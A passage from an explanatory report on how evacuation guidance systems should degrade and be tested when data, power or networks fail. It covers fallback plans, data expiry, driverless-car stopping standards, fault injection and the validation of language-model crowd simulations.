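Finally, the system needs to log every instruction and override, including who sent it, why, and when each sign, app or vehicle received it. People could use the log to settle disputes like the one over the late-night call in the Eaton Fire. They could also check how much of the time budget each step took, and whether three minutes was a realistic allowance for closing the gate.

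## How should guidance behave when data, power or networks fail, and how can that be tested?

An operator can correct a guidance system only while its messages still reach people. If the power or the network fails halfway through an evacuation, people will act on the last instruction they received, or on none.

In the two-road town, the 38-minute plan sends 30 cars a minute down road A and 20 down road B. By minute 15, 750 of the 1,200 cars have left and 450 are still at home. The table shows what happens if guidance fails at that moment.

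| After minute 15 | Last car reaches safety |
|---|---|
| Guidance keeps working | minute 38 |
| Guidance falls silent and everyone takes A | minute 40 |
| Guidance freezes and keeps sending 60 percent to A and 40 percent to B | minute 44 |
| Guidance freezes and sends everyone to B | minute 57.5 |

Silence adds only two minutes because most of the cars have already gone. Without any guidance, if everyone had taken A, the last car would have arrived at minute 50. A system that freezes on "take road B", perhaps after diverting everyone because of a brief crash on A, is therefore worse than no system.

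Freezing the 60/40 split is a less obvious mistake. The split was correct at minute 15, but under the plan, cars should stop joining road B at minute 18 because B is the longer drive. If the split never changes, cars keep joining B until minute 24. A system that stores only its latest instruction can therefore do more harm than one that stops giving instructions, so guidance systems should store the whole timetable.

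### A ladder of fallback steps

A fallback plan contains the instructions that apply when the guidance system is lost or no longer trusted. A town needs several plans, because losing the traffic data is a much smaller problem than losing every phone and sign.

| Step | What people receive | When to move down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Live routing | routes adjusted to current queues and closures | queue data expire, or the planner stops producing valid routes |
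| 2. Last checked plan | the complete timetable that staff last approved | the plan expires, or phones and signs lose contact for two minutes |
| 3. Zone plan | one fixed road for each zone, stored on phones and signs | someone finds danger on the assigned road, or the devices lose power |
| 4. Staff and static signs | directions from officers and wardens, printed maps | |

A sign that has lost its connection can't receive an order to change plans, so it has to detect the loss itself. The central system could send a short signal every 30 seconds, and a sign that missed four in a row would switch to its stored zone plan. Phones can do the same, since they can find their position by satellite without a mobile network.

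The zone plan works best if live routing has followed it from the start. Suppose it assigns 840 cars to A and 360 to B. If live routing has followed these zones, 390 A cars and 60 B cars remain at minute 15, and the stored plan still clears the town by minute 38. If live routing has ignored the zones, about 30 percent of the remaining cars belong to B zones, and the last one arrives just before minute 42, later than with silence. After a failure at minute 5, however, the same plan would finish at about minute 39, versus minute 47 with silence. Live routing should therefore follow the zone plan unless a queue or closure justifies a change.

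Stored plans don't change when a new fire starts, so the town should keep one for each likely closure. With two roads, that means three plans: both open, A closed and B closed. The phone message should also include what to do if the plan is wrong, for example "Take road A. If it is blocked, turn back and take road B."

Traffic engineers already use a similar series of fallbacks for adaptive signals, which adjust their timing to the cars they detect. Model requirements in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Arterial Management Program* make these signals stop adapting when a specified communications link fails. Operators need to be able to switch to a time-of-day timetable, or to signals that run separately, "without causing disruption to traffic flow". The requirements cover failures of equipment, communications and software.

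### When data should expire

A system can't move down a step at the right time unless it knows when its data have become too old. The limit depends on how fast the real situation can change:

$$a_{\text{max}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{r}$$

Here $a_{\text{max}}$ is the maximum acceptable age, $\varepsilon$ is the error the plan can tolerate, and $r$ is the fastest plausible rate of change. The table applies this to examples from earlier sections, with illustrative tolerances.

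| Data | Fastest change | Tolerated error | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density behind the crowded gate | 0.25 people per square metre each minute | 0.5 | 2 minutes |
| Queue at the fork with two equal roads | 20 cars a minute | 60 cars | 3 minutes |
| Fire perimeter | 2 miles an hour | 1.5 miles | 45 minutes |

The 1.5 miles for the fire is a two-mile safety margin minus the half mile the fire could travel during a 15-minute drive. If the wind doubles the fire's speed, the fire could cover a mile during the drive and the perimeter expires after 15 minutes, so a fixed limit chosen for a calm day would be far too long.

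The software has to measure the age of data from when someone observed the fire, not from when a server sent the file. Once data expire, it should treat the situation as unknown and not assume, for example, that an unreported queue is empty. A road closure should stay in force until someone reports the road open, but an old report that a road is open should lapse.

When queue data expires, live routes may be slow, which is a good reason to switch to the last checked plan. Expired hazard data is more serious because it can make a route deadly, and neither stored plan shows where the fire is now. If staff can still be reached, they should check the roads before the system repeats any route.

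### Power and networks that fail separately

US fire alarms have long had to work through a power cut. Campus Safety's *The Night the Lights Went Out in Berkeley* says that NFPA 72, the national fire alarm code, requires two independent and reliable power supplies, with an exception for certain uninterruptible supplies. The backup has to run the system in standby for 24 hours and then sound the alarm for five minutes, according to ESA's *5 Things You Need To Know About The 2022 Edition*. Systems that give spoken instructions need 15 minutes of alarm power. If the building also has an emergency generator, the batteries need to cover only four hours of standby (Mahoney, 2021).

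These durations suit a building that empties in a few minutes. A road sign built to the same minimum could go dark 15 minutes into the town's evacuation if the mains had already been off for a day. Guidance equipment should have enough power to last the whole clearance time, including for people who leave late.

The code also sets levels of "pathway survivability", or how well a circuit must withstand the emergency itself. An older version of the code, which is published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), applies these requirements to notification circuits and any others that emergency communications need to keep working. Extra functions also need a yearly test to verify that they don't impair the alarm. A city that shows advertisements on its evacuation signs should run a similar test.

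Two power supplies or networks give much less protection if one event can disable both. Suppose each of two communication links is down in 1 percent of emergencies. If they fail independently, both are down in 0.01 percent. If one failure in five has a cause that disables both links, such as a power cut at a shared mast, both are down in about 0.2 percent, roughly 20 times as often. Two mobile providers on the same mast are therefore a poor substitute for one mobile link and one radio link.

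Data sources should also be independent. Two apps that copy road closures from the same feed will show the same closures even when the feed is wrong. A camera and an officer on the road provide a better check. If their reports conflict, something is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which source is right, so the system should avoid the road if another is open and ask a person to verify its condition.

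### Changing control without turning people round

Moving between steps can itself cause trouble. If the network comes back for a minute and then drops out again, a poorly designed system would switch every sign twice. The system should move down a step as soon as a trigger occurs, but move back up only after the data have been sound for several minutes.

When live routing resumes, it should start from the instructions people are already following and adjust the share of traffic sent along each route in small steps. Drivers already on the road should keep their route unless it has become dangerous. If it has, the system should change the advice immediately and give the reason, because a driver told to turn round without explanation may suspect another fault.

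A human commander who takes over needs the same continuity. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer, meaning that the new controller starts from the old one's output. The commander's screen should open with the current plan, the age of its data, and which zones have and haven't received the plan. If the screen opened blank and the commander told everyone to use road A, officers might turn back drivers who were already well along road B.

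### Why stopping isn't always safe

Switching off or stopping a machine that gets into trouble can leave it in a hazardous place, even though it seems the cautious choice. "Minimal risk condition" is the usual engineering term for the state a driverless car ends up in when it can't finish a trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A car standing in a busy traffic lane could meet that definition, and many of the robotaxis stranded in San Francisco and Wuhan were standing in traffic.

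The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has proposed a minimum standard for this term. His 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, distinguishes between the condition a car can reach with whatever still works and the condition people should expect it to reach. The expected condition depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the quality of the driving software. Under this standard, the car must stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road or the vehicle makes that impossible.

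A car that has to stop in its lane because its driveshaft broke, or because a blizzard blocked the road for everyone, still meets the standard. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the software can do, but the driving system has failed because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder.

Smith argues that without such a floor, the standard becomes circular. A car that can only stop in its lane would always reach its own minimal risk condition, and a manufacturer could lower the standard by leaving out backup power. The argument is weakest on where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. Smith concedes that it is hard to classify a brake actuator, for instance. The main argument still holds, because a missing battery or a blind sensor is clearly the designer's responsibility.

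International rules have not fully closed the gap. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on what the drafters now call a "mitigated risk condition". Under that guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the guidance also notes that the performance requirements don't specify the end state. In a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE points out that manufacturers needn't report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place.

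At minimum, a failure of the guidance should never deprive people of a way to safety they would otherwise have had. An instruction to wait is the most likely to break this rule. In a staged evacuation, the 450 households still at home at minute 15 are waiting their turn. If they have been told to "wait for further instructions" and the network fails, some may wait until the fire arrives. If they have instead been told "Leave at 5:20 by road A unless you hear otherwise", they can leave without another message.

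Leaving can also be a dangerous default. Electrical Contractor's *More Than Just a Fire Alarm Code* explains that a mass notification system may now sometimes override a fire alarm. The change followed school incidents in which someone set off the alarm so that an attacker could shoot at students and teachers as they came out. If updates stop during a fire, an order to wait should become an order to leave. With a gunman or a toxic cloud outside, people should stay in until someone tells them they can leave or the building becomes dangerous. Planners have to choose the default for each hazard in advance, because a disconnected phone can't receive new instructions.

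### Drills, injected faults and silent running

A drill shows whether people understand the fallback. Staff could clear a stadium stand, switch off the guidance without warning and time how long people take to leave using the stored plan. They should also check whether the wardens know that they are now in charge.

Drills are too rare to show that a failure is unlikely. If 20 in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 successes in a row.

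Engineers can run far more tests on a copy of the software by breaking things on purpose, which they call fault injection. For a guidance system, useful faults include the following:

- Cut the mains power and the mobile network at the same moment.
- Send an hour-old fire perimeter with a current timestamp.
- Remove the target area from an alert, as happened in Los Angeles.
- Mark road A closed in one data source and open in another.
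- Restore the network for one minute, then cut it again.
- Send staff four times as many questions as they can answer.

An outdated fire perimeter is probably the hardest failure to detect. The software would have to detect that the mapped fire line hasn't moved for an hour in a strong wind, or that a camera shows flames outside it.

Faults also need testing in combination. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by driverless cars. A single disaster can cause all of these. Ten faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a computer can test them all overnight.

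Some tests need the real equipment. Mahoney explains that the fire alarm code requires staff to disconnect all primary power once a year, measure the current the system draws and compare it with what the batteries can supply. They must then sound the alarm on backup power for the full 5 or 15 minutes. Building managers already carry out this fault injection test, so a yearly test of evacuation signs on battery power seems reasonable.

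Software can also run alongside human commanders, receiving live data and recording the instructions it would have given, without anyone acting on them. Reviewers can then check whether it would have warned people earlier than the commanders did, used expired data or sent anyone toward danger. A stadium with 30 matches a year would provide 30 real crowds to study.

Silent running tests the software in real conditions at almost no risk, as long as staff agree on a danger level at which it may give its advice. But it can't show how people would have responded to the software's advice. If the software would have sent 1,000 people to the north exit, the cameras show only the queue that formed there without them. A system could pass a year of silent tests and still cause a jam on the first day it guides people, so after silent running it should guide small groups at routine events before it guides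 anyone in an emergency.

### Simulated evacuees

Researchers have begun to fill this gap with simulated people whose decisions come from a language model. Older crowd models mostly give everyone fixed rules. A language model can instead take an announcement and a short description of a person, and generate that person's choice to leave, wait or look for a relative. The result can look very realistic, so it is important to check what researchers have compared it with.

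*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency planners. The researchers first modelled how rumours spread online after an alert, but this didn't convince the planners because nobody could check the model against real conversations. They then modelled the university's graduation ceremony, which they could watch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules governed how the agents walked.

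The model included only students and the staff guiding them. At the real event in May 2025, the researchers saw that more than half of those present were family and friends, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. After the researchers added relatives and expanded the model to about 13,000 agents, three planners judged that its crowd movements matched their experience.

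The researchers then simulated severe weather. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of the agents by 23 percent, while moving staff around made little difference. The university began a feasibility review of the exit and changed its staff training and its procedures for different emergencies.

The new exit is worth investigating, but the 23 percent is not a reliable forecast. The planners had compared the model by eye with a calm crowd leaving a ceremony. Li and colleagues found that the planners' trust in the routine simulation carried over to the emergencies, but that trust isn't evidence that the model was right. The 80 percent target also leaves out 2,600 people, who probably include many of the slowest.

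Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, tested a later model of the same kind of event much more strictly. They filmed the departing crowds in 2025 and 2026 and estimated people's positions every 10 seconds for 25 minutes. They scored the simulation on how many people were in one busy area, where they stood and which way they walked, using the worse year's score each time.

A conventional model in which everyone walks to the nearest exit emptied the area too fast. The number of people there fell to half its peak after 7.8 minutes, compared with 11.3 and 11.8 minutes in the videos. The model also sent people in the wrong directions. When a language model, GPT-6 Luna, chose the destinations, directions improved in 15 of 16 matched runs, but timing got worse in 15 runs and positions got worse in 12.

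The older model had crowded people into the nearest exits, and the resulting jams partly made up for its agents never lingering. The new agents didn't linger either, but they spread out and left efficiently, so there were no longer jams to hide that error. Once the researchers let families gather for photographs, the new model's typical error was lower than the older model's on all three measures. Someone who had looked only at the older model's timing might have trusted it without noticing that its errors partly cancelled out.

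This is the best validation among these simulations, but it covers one stadium, one camera and an ordinary departure. The researchers also improved the model using the same videos they scored it on. They plan a fairer test on the 2027 ceremony. Even a good result wouldn't show how people leave in a fire, when they would presumably not stop for photographs but might search harder for their children.

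Simulations of actual emergencies have less to check against. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an armed attack in a plaza, with a total of 704 pedestrians across many runs. Of those who learned of a usable exit, 89.5 percent escaped, compared with about 1 percent of the rest. But the software allowed agents to plan routes only through places they had observed, so someone who knew of no exit could hardly reach one. The difference in escape rates is therefore weak evidence for the value of better exit information.

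The agents had been instructed to treat seeing the threat directly as strong evidence of danger, and after such a sighting they also judged the situation dangerous in 99.6 percent of cases. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet established whether the agents' judgments and route choices match those of real people. One simulated pedestrian knew that a gate was closed but kept walking toward it to check. Researchers could test whether real people do this, and whether a message that names another exit stops them from walking to the closed gate.

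In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave 600 simulated office workers one of six personalities and up to five increasingly urgent fire warnings, to which they could respond by leaving, staying or panicking. Most "neurotic" agents panicked, and only 20 percent of "extraverted" ones left. But the neurotic agents' description included "anxious" and "emotionally unstable", and the extraverted agents were also described as "irresponsible", "careless" and "relaxed". The experiment shows that the language model follows the description it is given, but provides little evidence about extraverts. It would be a poor basis for deciding how to word a warning, since mass panic is rare in real emergencies. The researchers leave validation against real evacuations to future work.

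Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026) compared two agents in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, checking that the one described as cautious kept farther from a fire than the one described as risk-prone. They tried the full simulation with at most five agents. No dataset, they explain, records the successive decisions of real evacuees. They plan to compare the agents' departure times with known patterns and to test the agents at junctions where human volunteers have already chosen a route.

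These simulations are already useful for finding situations that a planner forgot, such as families blocking an aisle, but they aren't yet good enough to certify a guidance system. To test them convincingly, researchers would publish a prediction before a drill, including how much longer people will take when the guidance fails, and then compare it with what happens. A city could require crowd simulations to meet strict credibility criteria, as the new UN driving rules do for virtual testing tools (UN News, 2026).

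### Pass or fail

A list of minimum requirements is safer than an average score, in which years of uneventful days would offset one disastrous failure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a driverless system is ready for release. They include cybersecurity, predicted collisions and "impeded progress", so getting in the way counts as well as crashing. The table lists proposed requirements for guidance in the two-road town.

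| Test | Requirement to pass |
|---|---|
| Guidance fails at any minute | the last car arrives no later than if the system had gone silent at that minute |
| Hazard data expire | no new route relies on them until staff have checked the road |
| Phones and signs lose contact | all of them show the same stored plan within two minutes |
| A zone is told to wait | the message says when or how the wait ends |
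| Live routing returns | nobody already on the road is turned back, except to avoid danger |
| Mains power fails | phone alerts and signs work for 100 minutes, twice the unguided clearance time |

The first requirement is deliberately stricter than beating an evacuation that never had guidance. After a failure at minute 15, the frozen 60/40 split gets the last car out at minute 44, compared with minute 50 in a fully unguided evacuation. It still doesn't meet the requirement, because the last car would have been out at minute 40 if the system had stopped giving guidance when it failed.

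This depends on what drivers would do without guidance. If half of the remaining 450 cars took road B, the last would arrive at about minute 46 and the frozen split would pass. The tester should therefore set the unguided baseline beforehand, preferably from a drill or traffic counts, because an operator who chose it after seeing the results could make almost any system look safe. When in doubt, the tester should use the faster estimate.

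Tests cannot prove that a system's guidance will never be worse than no guidance, but one clear failure is enough reason to keep the system from instructing the public. It could still warn staff while engineers repair it. Engineers should rerun every test after each software update, even a small one, because Genasys traced the false Los Angeles alert to a newer version of its user interface.
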